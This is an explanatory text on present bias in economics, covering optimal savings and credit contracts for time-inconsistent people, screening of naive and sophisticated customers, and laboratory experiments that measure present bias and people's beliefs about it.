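With three levels of need, the best contract may include a plan that makes the saver throw away part of her budget, because the waste stops her from choosing that plan when she doesn't need it. The best contract is simpler when needs can take any value in a range.

Let the need be equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and let β = 0.8. A self with a need above 1.2 then spends as an unbiased person would with a need above 1.5, and no such need exists. From today's point of view, there is no reason to let her spend more at a need of 1.4 than at 1.3, so the designer should set one plan for all needs above 1.2. Amador and colleagues prove that this plan should cover some lower needs as well. It should start at the need θₚ for which

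θₚ/β = the average of all needs at or above θₚ.

The right side is the need that a single plan for this whole range should serve. The left side is the need that the self at θₚ acts on, so she would choose that plan anyway.

| β | She chooses freely when her need is at most | Minimum savings out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 46.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 47.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 48.2 |
| 0.5 or less | never | 50 |

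The contract is a savings floor with complete freedom above it, and the floor rises as the bias grows.

Amador and colleagues prove that a floor is the best possible contract if and only if, among needs below θₚ, higher needs are not too much rarer than slightly lower ones. A need that is 1 percent higher can be at most about 6 percent less common when β = 0.8, and at most about 3 percent less common when β = 0.5.

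Suppose the designer removes a few neighbouring options above the floor. A saver who would have chosen one of them moves to one edge of the gap or the other. By today's standard, she gains if she moves towards saving and loses if she moves towards spending. If the likelihood of needs falls steeply as needs grow, she moves towards saving often enough that a floor with a gap is better than a floor alone.

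A saver who understands her bias can set this floor herself. If a bank offers two accounts at the same interest rate, one she can use next month and one she can't touch until later, she puts 47.2 into the locked account. A naive saver with the same β locks away nothing, because she expects to choose well next month.

Anyone else who sets the savings floor has to know β. In the 2003 version, Amador and colleagues find that a floor is still the best policy when people differ in how strongly they are tempted and all face the same rule. But a single floor is too high for some people and too low for others, so a bank or government has a reason to ask people how biased they are.

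### Who lies about being biased

*Commitment, Flexibility, and Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti 2015) studies a provider who offers different contracts to people with different degrees of bias. Unlike the designer of the savings floor, this provider can attach a fee or a reward to each choice. If he knows each person's bias, he can reward saving by just enough to offset it and still let the person respond to her needs, so commitment and flexibility no longer conflict.

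A constructed example shows how these contracts work and why they fail when bias is private. A bank offers accounts to two women, who sign before the month begins and can't save any other way. For each woman, a deposit means giving up 7 in immediate spending in an ordinary month, or 11 in a bad one, to receive 10 later. The two kinds of month are equally likely, so the best plan is to deposit only in ordinary months, for an average gain of 1.5.

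Clara has no present bias, so she follows this plan unaided, and the bank can charge her a monthly fee of 1.5. Ines knows that she has β = 0.5. In an ordinary month, a deposit is worth −7 + 5 = −2 to her when the time comes, so she needs an immediate bonus of 2 to make it. In a bad month she won't deposit even with the bonus. An account with the bonus is worth ½ × (3 + 2) = 2.5 to her when she signs, so the bank charges her 2.5 a month and pays out an average of 1 in bonuses. It earns 1.5 from each woman, and both save exactly when they should.

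If the bank can't tell them apart, Clara will claim to be biased to get Ines's account. The bonus on that account would lead her to deposit in bad months too, since −11 + 10 + 2 = 1. The account is worth 3 to her, which leaves 0.5 after the fee, while her own account leaves her nothing. The bank therefore has to cut Clara's fee to 1 so that she reports truthfully.

The bank can avoid this by requiring a deposit every month in Ines's account. The account is then worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 to either woman. At a fee of 1, Clara gains nothing by taking it, because her self-control can't help her when every deposit is required.

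| Account for people like Ines | Profit from each Clara | Profit from each Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 2, free to skip | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Compulsory deposit | 1.5 | 1.0 |

A profit-seeking bank therefore chooses the rigid account if more than half its customers are like Clara. Ines then has to deposit in bad months, when she shouldn't, so that the bank can charge Clara more.

With many levels of saving, the bank can keep some flexibility in the biased person's account, but Galperti proves that it trims both ends of the range. In a version titled *Optimal Screening of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti (2013) gives an example with four situations, in which a person should save 2, save 1, withdraw 1 or withdraw 2. The biased person's account might lead her to save 0.9 in the first two and withdraw 0.5 in the others. As the share of consistent people in the market approaches 100%, the range of choices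 in her account shrinks towards a single fixed amount.

American retirement accounts also limit deposits and withdrawals, which Galperti regards as broadly consistent with the theory. This is weak evidence, since a government that gives tax relief on deposits has reason to cap them anyway.

### Options that keep someone else away

Ines may also have a reason to lie. Suppose now that 30 percent of months are good, 10 percent are ordinary and 60 percent are bad, and that a deposit costs only 3 in a good month. Ines deposits in good months without help, so she needs the bonus only in the ordinary months, one in ten. With the bonus account, Clara would deposit and collect the bonus every month.

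| | Bonus account | Account without a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Clara before the fee | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Value to Ines before the fee | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Fee | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The bank charges Ines 3.2 for the bonus account. Clara could gain 0.6 by taking that account, so the bank cuts the fee for her own account, which has no bonus, to 1.8. At that fee, Ines would gain 0.3 from Clara's account. She prefers the lower fee to help in ordinary months, so she claims to be consistent.

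Galperti shows that the seller can often add an option that Clara will ignore, whereas in standard screening models he would now have to change what she does. Suppose Clara's account also offers a cash advance of 10 now, with 12 to be repaid later. Clara never uses it. Ines knows that she would take it every month, because she would count the 12 as 6, and would lose 2 each time. Clara's account is then worth only 0.1 to Ines before the fee, so she goes back to telling the truth.

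If the bank can't make the added option tempting enough, it has to distort Clara's savings after all. In an earlier draft of the published article, under the same title, Galperti (2012) proves that if a monopolist needs unused options, so does a planner who cares less about profit. The planner gives biased people more flexible accounts, which consistent people find more attractive. The planner then has to offer consistent people a larger discount, which in turn attracts biased people.

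The cash advance works because Ines is sophisticated. A naive woman with the same β believes she is like Clara, so she sees no danger in the advance. If she picks Clara's account, she takes the advance every month, skips the deposit in ordinary months and ends up 1.7 worse off on average than with no account.

### Plans that the customer expects to follow and doesn't

A naive customer who answers honestly can report only the bias she believes she has. In *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) work out what firms offer her when they know her actual bias.

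Their example has three periods, no interest and a total income, which we set at 100. The customer has β = 0.5 and δ = 1, values each amount at its square root and expects to have no bias from the second period on. If she had to choose one fixed plan today, she would spend 66.7 now and 16.7 in each later period.

A firm can instead offer her 29.6 now and a choice in the second period between taking nothing then and 185.2 in the third period, or taking 29.6 then and 8.6 in the third. She expects to wait for the 185.2, which makes this contract as attractive to her as the fixed plan. When the second period comes, she prefers the immediate 29.6, and the firm keeps 32.1 of her 100.

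Competition between firms removes the profit but not the false expectation. Gottlieb and Zhang's formulas then give these plans.

| | Now | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the naive customer expects | 44.4 | 0 | 277.8 |
| What she gets | 44.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| What a sophisticated customer buys | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Best plan by long-run welfare | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The firm promises 322 out of an income of 100 because it knows it will never have to pay. Credit contracts can work the same way. In a 2010 model by Heidhues and Kőszegi, lenders offer cheap early repayment, which borrowers expect to use, but the borrowers repay late and pay a penalty.

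The naive customer nevertheless has higher long-run welfare than the sophisticated one. The sophisticated customer spends four times as much now as in any later period, as her present self wants. The naive customer spends less now because she believes she will receive a fortune if she waits.

### Why a longer contract can help a naive customer

With more periods, the firm repeats the offer. In each period the customer expects to start waiting, but takes the immediate money and puts off the cut in her spending until the last period, when she no longer can. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that her actual spending matches that of a time-consistent person who underweights the last period by the factor β. This underweighting matters less in longer contracts because it affects only one period.

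For a customer with β = 0.5, δ = 0.9, a matching interest rate and square-root utility, their formulas imply the following losses as a share of lifetime spending.

| Periods | Loss for a naive customer | Loss for a sophisticated customer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 7.1% |

As the contract gets longer, the naive customer's loss shrinks toward zero, but the sophisticated customer's does not, because she overspends in the first period regardless of the contract's length. Anyone who underestimates her bias at all gets the same contract, so the degree of naivety makes no difference.

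The result requires that the firm can always promise enough later money to outweigh the temptation. Gottlieb and Zhang's theorem assumes that utility has an upper limit, which could make such promises impossible. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, note that the underlying characterisation applies when utility has no limit, and cite work by Citanna and colleagues that also finds nearly efficient timing over long horizons.

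If one firm has all the bargaining power, a long contract still spreads the customer's spending efficiently over time, but she ends up worse off than if she had refused it. She accepts because she overvalues what she will receive. A legal right to walk away can help a strongly biased customer in a short contract, because firms then lend her less, but it can't help when the contract is long enough.

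Gottlieb and Zhang also find several conditions under which the loss remains.

- Firms don't know β. A consistent customer could take the contract in the first table, wait as promised and collect 322 for an income of 100. To keep such customers out, firms give more biased people contracts with too little saving, however long the horizon. People claim to be biased here for the same reason as Clara did.
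- Customers can deal with several firms at once. A customer with a promise of 277.8 in the third period could borrow against it in the second. Firms therefore stop making such promises, and nobody gets any commitment.
- The contract covers effort instead of money. A naive worker then expects to finish the job early and keeps postponing part of it. Suppose that a job takes 70 hours over three weeks, the burden of each week's work grows with the square of the hours, and β = 0.5. The naive worker ends up working 10, 20 and 40 hours. A sophisticated worker would commit herself to 14, 28 and 28.

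### When impatience is random

Penalties for spending early do not prove that customers are naive, or even that their preferences are time-inconsistent. Chatterjee and Garrett replace present bias with a discount factor that changes at random. The customer learns each period how patient she is, and she follows a plan that covers every case.

Suppose a saver's discount factor is 0.4 with probability 3/4 and 0.9 otherwise. When it is 0.4, she prefers 50 now to 100 a period later, which is worth 40 to her. Asked about the same choice in the future, she uses the average factor of 0.525 and prefers the 100. Her preferences are consistent, although the switch looks like present bias.

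In one version of the model, the customer is always impatient but believes she will sometimes be patient. Firms again offer her generous terms for waiting, and she again takes the early money on worse terms. As her belief that she will be patient approaches certainty, her contract approaches the one Gottlieb and Zhang predict for a fully naive customer.

Chatterjee and Garrett find that firms penalize early spending even when customers correctly predict how patient they will be. When a customer signs, she wants more utility in the cases where she turns out to be patient, because she will then value later spending more. But she could claim to be patient when she isn't. The firm discourages this by paying late under the patient option, and it gives worse terms to customers who take their money early.

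The two papers also judge welfare differently. Gottlieb and Zhang use the preferences of a patient long-run self, while Chatterjee and Garrett assume a single self and use the preferences she turns out to have. By that second standard, customers often spend too late, because they overestimate their patience and the contract caters to that belief. If their beliefs are correct, a regulator with no more information than the firms can't improve on the market. Intervention can therefore be justified for one contract and not for a nearly identical one, depending on a fact about preferences that the contract doesn't reveal.

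### What a designer can learn by asking

Separating sophisticated people from naive ones can cost nothing. In Gottlieb and Zhang's model, a sophisticated customer sees that she would never collect the 277.8 payment, so she doesn't choose that contract. A naive customer expects to collect it and sees no reason to prefer a fixed plan.

Yu (2017), in *Optimal Retirement Policies With Time-Inconsistent Agents*, studies a government that can't observe how productive workers are, how biased they are or how aware they are of their bias. The government promises naive workers generous pensions if they work hard when young, but they later give up part of the pension for immediate money. It protects sophisticated workers from temptation if they work hard. A productive one who pretends to be unproductive will later be offered early money that she knows she couldn't resist.

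Workers sort themselves correctly between the two schemes. In Yu's calculations for a population in which everyone is biased, the gain over the best policy without such options is 0.46 percent of total consumption. The method works less well if some workers are time-consistent, because neither false hopes nor protection from temptation gets them to reveal their productivity. It also works less well if utility has limits, because the government then can't make large enough promises and threats.

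The strength of the bias is harder to learn. A sophisticated person knows her β, but she will report it truthfully only if the contracts make that worthwhile. In the bank example, this required either a discount for Clara or a rigid account for Ines.

A fully naive person can't report her own bias because she doesn't know she has one. Suppose two women both have β̃ = 1 and differ only in β, which is 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second. They make the same forecasts, so they rank contracts whose costs and benefits all lie in the future in the same order. No menu of such contracts can separate them, although the first woman may need a large bonus to save and the second a small one. John notes that people who misjudge their income or attention can also choose the wrong commitment contract.

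The designer can learn more by including an immediate payment. As in the second-price auction, what someone will pay today for a benefit next month depends on her actual β, not on β̃. Her offer therefore reveals β if she can't borrow and has nothing to gain from seeming biased. If a low offer brings a savings bonus, Clara will make a low offer too.

The bank could instead give the bonus only to customers who miss deposits. This would reach naive customers, who would never have asked for it. But in the first version of the example, with two kinds of month, Clara gains 0.5 a month from the bonus account. She could skip one deposit in an ordinary month to qualify, lose 3, and recover the loss within six months.

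## Laboratory auctions and experiments that measure present bias

A bank that offers better terms to present-biased customers gives everyone a reason to misreport. An experimenter can avoid this problem by paying people based on what they report about their patience, under rules that make truthful reports their best choice.

### Auctions that the most patient bidder wins

Olivola and Wang (2015), in *Patience auctions*, ran auctions with 60 Princeton undergraduates, who bid in groups of 15. Each student took part in eight money-bid auctions and eight time-bid auctions. In the money-bid auctions, the experimenters fixed a delay between one day and one year, and each student bid the smallest later sum she would accept instead of $10 that day. The lowest bidder received the later payment, and the others received $10. In the time-bid auctions, the experimenters fixed a later sum between $15 and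 $100, and each student bid the longest time she would wait for it. The student who bid the longest wait received the later sum. At the end, the experimenters randomly selected one auction to count for payment.

Half of the students bid under second-price rules. The winner of a money-bid auction then received the second-lowest sum bid, and the winner of a time-bid auction waited the second-longest time bid. Vickrey's argument for truthful bidding applies to both. If D(t) is the weight a student gives to money t days away, her gain from waiting t days for a sum m instead of taking $10 is D(t)m − 10. This gain rises with the sum and falls with the wait, so it crosses zero only once in either auction.

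Suppose a student would give up $10 today only for at least $15 in a month. If she bids $13 in a money-bid auction and the lowest rival bid is $14, she wins $14 in a month, which is worth less to her than $10 today. If she bids $17 and the lowest rival bid is $16, she misses a $16 payment that she would have preferred to the $10. In a time-bid auction for $15, she should bid one month, because a longer bid could make her wait too long and a shorter bid could lose her a wait she would have accepted.

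The winner can't change her mind later and take the $10, so her perceived bias β̃ doesn't affect her bid. Patience auctions can therefore measure β, but not whether people know their own β.

If each student has a single function D, both auctions should reveal it. Olivola and Wang fitted D(t) = βe^(−rt), where r is a daily discount rate, to each student's money bids and time bids separately. They also asked 30 other students the same questions without paying them. The table gives the median estimates.

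| Method | r, money bids | r, time bids | β, money bids | β, time bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| First-price auction | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Unpaid survey | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

Students looked more present-biased when they bid money and more impatient over long delays when they bid time. In the second-price auctions, the estimates from money bids imply that the median student needs about $13.30 to wait one day and about $40 to wait a year, while the estimates from time bids imply $10.30 and $44. The difference in r between the two tasks was statistically significant in these auctions, but the difference in β was not. Only 42 percent of all students fit the same type of discount function in both tasks.

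The winner of a first-price money-bid auction receives the sum she named, so she has a reason to ask for more than the smallest sum she would accept. Asking for more makes her look more present-biased than she is. Olivola and Wang include these auctions because the incentive to exaggerate should be the same for money bids and time bids, so it can't explain the gap between the two.

The disagreement also affects the second-price auctions, where truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. A student does best by stating the sum at which she is indifferent, but she may not give an equivalent answer if the experimenter asks about waiting times instead. Olivola and Wang suggest that people who think about money attend mostly to the first few days of a delay, while people who think about time spread their attention more evenly.

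Another possibility is that many students find the calculation hard. Benjamin Enke and his co-authors found that people make nearly the same "hyperbolic" choices in equally difficult tasks that involve no delay. This explanation fits a result from the second-price time-bid auctions, in which the median student offered to wait much less time for $100 than for $90.

Even a correctly calculated bid may measure something other than patience. Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, point out that people who can borrow and save should compare a later payment with the market interest rate. Their bids would then reflect that rate, not β. Discount rates of 0.3 percent a day are far above what banks pay, so the students probably did not reason this way. But those who lacked cash might have bid impatiently without being present-biased.

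### Second-price auctions with a delayed endowment

Experimenters usually give subjects money to bid with, and people may be careless with money they have just received. Zhang, Nayga and Depositario, in *Learning and the possibility of losing own money reduce overbidding* (2019), varied when subjects received the money. They recruited 120 undergraduates in the Philippines, who bid in groups of ten in 20 rounds of second-price auctions. In each round, each student learned what the prize was worth to her, between 1 and 100 experimental dollars (ten were worth one peso).

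Zhang and colleagues gave every student an endowment of 150 pesos, about $3.60, and assigned 30 students to each of four treatments. In three of them, students received the endowment two weeks before the auctions, on the day of the auctions, or two weeks after, and they collected their winnings or paid their losses on the day of the auctions. In the fourth, students received everything in one sum two weeks after the auctions. The researchers measured how far bids exceeded values.

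| Treatment | Average overbid, rounds 1–10 | Average overbid, rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the day | 21.2 | 28.4 |
| Endowment two weeks before | 22.7 | 26.2 |
| Endowment two weeks after | 20.6 | 12.1 |
| Everything two weeks after | 24.1 | 25.8 |

Four out of five bids were above the bidder's value. In the last ten rounds with same-day payment, the winner paid 130.5 on average, although no prize was worth more than 100. With truthful bids, the price would have averaged about 82.

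Overbidding fell substantially only when students had to cover losses on the day and had not yet received their endowment. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overbidding is a mistake that people correct once it costs them their own money. In support of this, students in all treatments tended to bid less after losses, though the effect was statistically clear in only two. However, the losses were small, since overpaying by 30 cost a student three pesos, about seven US cents.

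Some students' shortage of cash complicates the comparison. Zhang and colleagues looked separately at the 32 students who had brought less than 146 pesos. In the last ten rounds, these students bid about 30 less in each of the other three treatments than when they received everything on the day of the experiment. Among students with more cash, only the delayed endowment reduced bids.

Present bias should not cause any of these differences. In every treatment, the winner receives the prize's value and pays the price on the same date, so β scales both equally and bidding one's value remains a dominant strategy.

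Present bias could matter if people also enjoy winning, because the enjoyment is immediate. Suppose a student would pay 25 above her value for the pleasure of winning if payment were due the same day. With β = 0.7, she would pay 25/0.7, or about 36, above her value if payment were due two weeks later. The average overbid was 24.8 when students received everything the same day and 24.9 when they received everything later. These similar averages are only weak evidence against such an effect, because Zhang and colleagues found a higher probability of overbidding with late payment in a further analysis that took students' cash into account.

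The experiment's measure of impatience can't identify β either. Each student chose between 50 pesos that day and sums from 52 to 90 pesos two weeks later. Separating present bias from ordinary impatience would have required a second set of choices with both payments in the future.

### Measuring the bias and people's beliefs about it

To measure β̃, an experimenter has to compare what people expect to do with what they actually do. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) did this by having participants do tedious tasks. Participants chose how much work to do at various wages, sometimes for the same day and sometimes for a later one, and predicted their own later choices. They are present-biased if they choose less work when it is due immediately than when it is due later, and naive if they fail to predict this.

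Their method assumes that people have the same β for work and for money. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, drop this assumption by varying the delay to payment as well as the delay to work. Their participants typed strings of characters online on three consecutive days and received all their pay on the third. When they chose on day 2 how much to type that day, the work was immediate but the pay was a day away. On day 3, both were immediate. Comparing these two choices reveals β for money, and comparing choices about the same day with choices about later days reveals β for work.

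Each participant made 30 choices and 15 predictions. The number of strings rose faster than the pay, so that few people would want to do either the minimum or the maximum. One job required typing one string, five jobs required 15, and thirteen jobs required 91.

On average, participants chose to type 14 percent more strings when the work was for a later day than when it was for the same day, and they predicted about three quarters of this difference. In the fitted cost curve, the burden of typing one more string rises roughly with the cube of the number of strings. This implies that later work felt about 1/1.14³ ≈ 0.67 times as burdensome as immediate work. The full statistical model gives a β of 0.70, or 0.79 if δ is set to 1. A modest change in behaviour therefore implies a large bias, whose estimated size depends on the shape of the cost curve.

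Cerrone and colleagues compare their results with three earlier experiments. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) measured β for work and money separately but did not measure β̃. Fedyk (2024) used Augenblick and Rabin's method and also asked participants to predict what other people would do.

| Experiment | β, work | β̃, work | β, money | β̃, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger | 0.89 | | 0.99 | |
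| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.81–0.84 | 1.00–1.01 | Same as for work | Same as for work |
| Fedyk | 0.82–0.86 | 1.03–1.05 | Same as for work | Same as for work |
| Cerrone and colleagues | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.93–1.09 | 0.95–1.04 |

All four experiments found present bias for work. On average, participants in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment and in Fedyk's were almost completely naive about their own bias, while those in Cerrone and colleagues' experiment foresaw part of it. The shorter gap between sessions in Cerrone and colleagues' experiment may explain the difference, since tomorrow's choice is easier to predict than next week's. Fedyk's participants were much better at judging other people's bias, estimating others' β at 0.87.

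The estimates of β̃ are imprecise. In Cerrone and colleagues' preferred models, the β̃ estimate of 0.80 is not statistically significantly different from the β estimate of 0.70 or from 1, so their data can't rule out full sophistication or full naivety for the average participant. They recruited 138 people, of whom 108 answered every question. Their main analysis uses 80, after they removed people whose answers did not vary or were often inconsistent.

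They also estimated β and β̃ for 77 individuals. The median β for work was 0.91. About two thirds of these people were present-biased, and roughly three quarters of the present-biased predicted at least some bias. Partial awareness was therefore common, but we can't tell from this how many people knew their β accurately. Individual estimates of β varied widely. Four people were below 0.1 and others were well above 1, which would mean a bias towards the future. Some of this variation is noise, because each person made so few choices.

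Experiments with money give less consistent results. Cerrone and colleagues found no significant present bias for money on average, and about as many people were future-biased as present-biased. In *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2022) found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 low-income Chinese high school students. Students who can't easily borrow may plan to spend cash at once, in which case a present bias for consumption would show up as one for money. An auction designer can't assume that a β estimated in one setting applies in another.

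### Whether the measurements have a dominant strategy

Cerrone and colleagues paid participants for one randomly drawn choice per day. No other participant affects the result, so a person who weighs probabilities linearly should answer every question honestly, as if it were the only one. This reasoning again relies on the independence axiom, so the method fails for the same people who lack a dominant strategy in an auction for a lottery ticket.

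The random draw may also change the bias. When a choice has only a small chance of counting, even an immediate consequence is uncertain. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to count. If this holds generally, methods that use a random draw underestimate the bias people have when they must actually pay or work.

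The prediction task has no dominant strategy, even for someone who weighs probabilities linearly. Cerrone and colleagues paid a bonus of 20 pence if a randomly chosen prediction was within two jobs of the participant's later choice. A sophisticated participant who wants to work more tomorrow can predict a large number today, so that her later self has to work more to earn the bonus. Her best prediction therefore depends on how her later self will respond. Someone who is sure she will choose seven jobs earns the bonus with any prediction from five to nine, so she has little reason to be precise.

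Cerrone and colleagues kept the bonus small to discourage people from using it as a commitment device, but the small bonus also weakened the incentive to think carefully. Each prediction was worth only 1.33 pence on average. About 87 percent of predictions fell within the range that earned the bonus, so it did little to separate accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones.

### Students who set their own deadlines

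Experimenters have also looked for sophistication by offering commitment devices, since a fully naive person would not want one. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, paid 278 students at New York University to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words. Some had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each. Students could work whenever they liked but had to finish a list within two hours of opening it. Some groups could set themselves earlier deadlines, and a student who missed a deadline lost the payment.

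Some students set deadlines, but the deadlines did not help. With one list, 31 percent of the students who could set a deadline did so. With three lists, between 33 and 62 percent set one for the first list, depending on the session.

| Deadlines | One list: share completed | Three lists: share completed |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end of the experiment | 46% | 47% |
| Evenly spaced by the experimenters | | 41% |
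| Optional, set by the student | 57% | 37% |

The difference for one list could be due to chance. For three lists, the students who could set deadlines completed significantly fewer than those with only the final deadline.

This contrasts with a well-known finding by Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) that self-set deadlines improve students' work. Bisin and Hyndman reanalysed the data from the first of Ariely and Wertenbroch's two studies and found a significant improvement in the final grade, which included other work, but not in the assignments with deadlines.

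Before they started, the students with three lists estimated their chance of finishing all three at 83 to 90 percent. Only 30 to 38 percent did. Many gave up after the software reported a mistake in a list without showing where it was. Of those who gave up on the first list, 92 percent never tried the second. A deadline made this worse because students tended to begin shortly before it and then had no time to correct mistakes. Fewer than half of those who began a few hours before a deadline finished, compared with at least 70 percent of those who began a week or more ahead.

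Present bias accounts for only part of this. Bisin and Hyndman used survey answers to predict which students would set a deadline, and classified those students, 42 percent of the total, as present-biased. They delayed their work when they had one list, but with three lists they finished as quickly as the others. The classification assumes that wanting a deadline is a sign of present bias, which also needs testing. Students in both groups gave up equally often after a failed attempt, so their overconfidence seems to be separate from their beliefs about their own present bias (β̃).

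### Commitments that people accept and then break

Similarly, more than half of the savers John studied in the Philippines defaulted on a plan they had chosen. Four out of five had chosen the smallest penalty the bank allowed. Their households reported emergencies at a rate of about 3 percent a week, which is too low to explain why so many stopped right after opening the account. John also offered a second group an account that only blocked withdrawals. A larger share, 42 percent, accepted it, but 79 percent of them never made another deposit.

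John collected results from other studies, which show that this pattern is common.

| Commitment | Share who accepted | Share of those who followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Savings account that blocks withdrawals until a goal | 28% | 10% of those with a target amount reached it within a year |
| Savings that smokers lose if they fail a nicotine test | 11% | 34% |
| John's instalment plan with a self-chosen penalty | 27% | 45% |
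| Pledge not to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% |
| Work contract that halves pay if output is too low | 36% | 97% |

The workers in the last row chose cautious targets but could not choose the penalty, which was large. These figures do not measure welfare, because some people who break a commitment may still benefit from having tried to keep it.

Low demand for commitment does not prove that people are naive. John's model explains why with the example of a saver who may lose her income. Suppose she earns 100 in each of two periods and wants something that costs 160 and is worth 180 to her. She has to save 60 in the first period, and in each period there is a 30 percent chance that she earns nothing. If β = 0.3, when she has to save the 60, she values the expected benefit at only 0.3 × (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 80) = 22, so she needs a penalty of 38 to save.

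If she is sophisticated, she knows she would pay this penalty whenever she lost her first income. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 38 ≈ 11, more than the expected gain of 0.7² × 20 = 9.8 from the purchase, so she refuses to commit. If her β̃ is 0.5, she thinks a penalty of 23 is enough to make her save and will cost her only about 7 on average. She signs, fails to save and loses 23. A fully naive person also refuses, because she expects to save without help.

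People can therefore demand commitment that harms them, and those most aware of their own present bias can refuse it. In line with this, Cerrone and colleagues cite a finding by Carrera and colleagues that making people more sophisticated can reduce their demand for commitment.

### What a forecast error costs a bidder

Ma and colleagues proved that every participant in the two-bid penalty mechanism has a dominant strategy by her own forecast. The experiments suggest how wrong that forecast might be. In the earlier example, a bidder wants a place in a class with a later benefit of 8, and her effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The table shows her bid in a second-price auction and what the place is worth to her, given how often she will actually go.

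| β | β̃ | Her bid | Real value of the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (earlier example) | 1 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.82 (close to Augenblick and Rabin) | 1 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| 0.70 (Cerrone and colleagues) | 0.80 | 1.54 | 1.46 |

A bidder with the average biases measured in the experiments overbids by only 3 to 5 percent. She mispredicts her own behavior only on days when the effort is between β and β̃ times the benefit, which are rare when effort varies widely.

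The error matters more when the effort is always the same. Suppose a class requires an effort of 14 and gives a later benefit of 16, and a bidder with β = 0.70 and β̃ = 0.80 can attend four times in five. In the two-bid mechanism, she thinks she needs a penalty of 14 − 0.80 × 16 = 1.2 to make herself attend, but she actually needs 14 − 0.70 × 16 = 2.8. If her rivals bid no more than 1.2, she chooses a penalty of 1.2 and expects to gain 1.36, but she stays at home and loses 1.2.

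Averages also don't show the most naive bidders, who are more likely to win. The individual estimates by Cerrone and colleagues are too noisy to show how many of them there are.

The forecast may also be wrong for reasons that β̃ doesn't measure. Suppose attending a class is worth a net 6 to a bidder who thinks she will go 85 percent of the time but goes only 35 percent of the time, an error about as large as that of Bisin and Hyndman's students. She will bid 5.10 for a place worth 2.10 to her. Bidding 5.10 is still her dominant strategy given her forecast, and she would make the same mistake without present bias if she underestimated how often she would give up.
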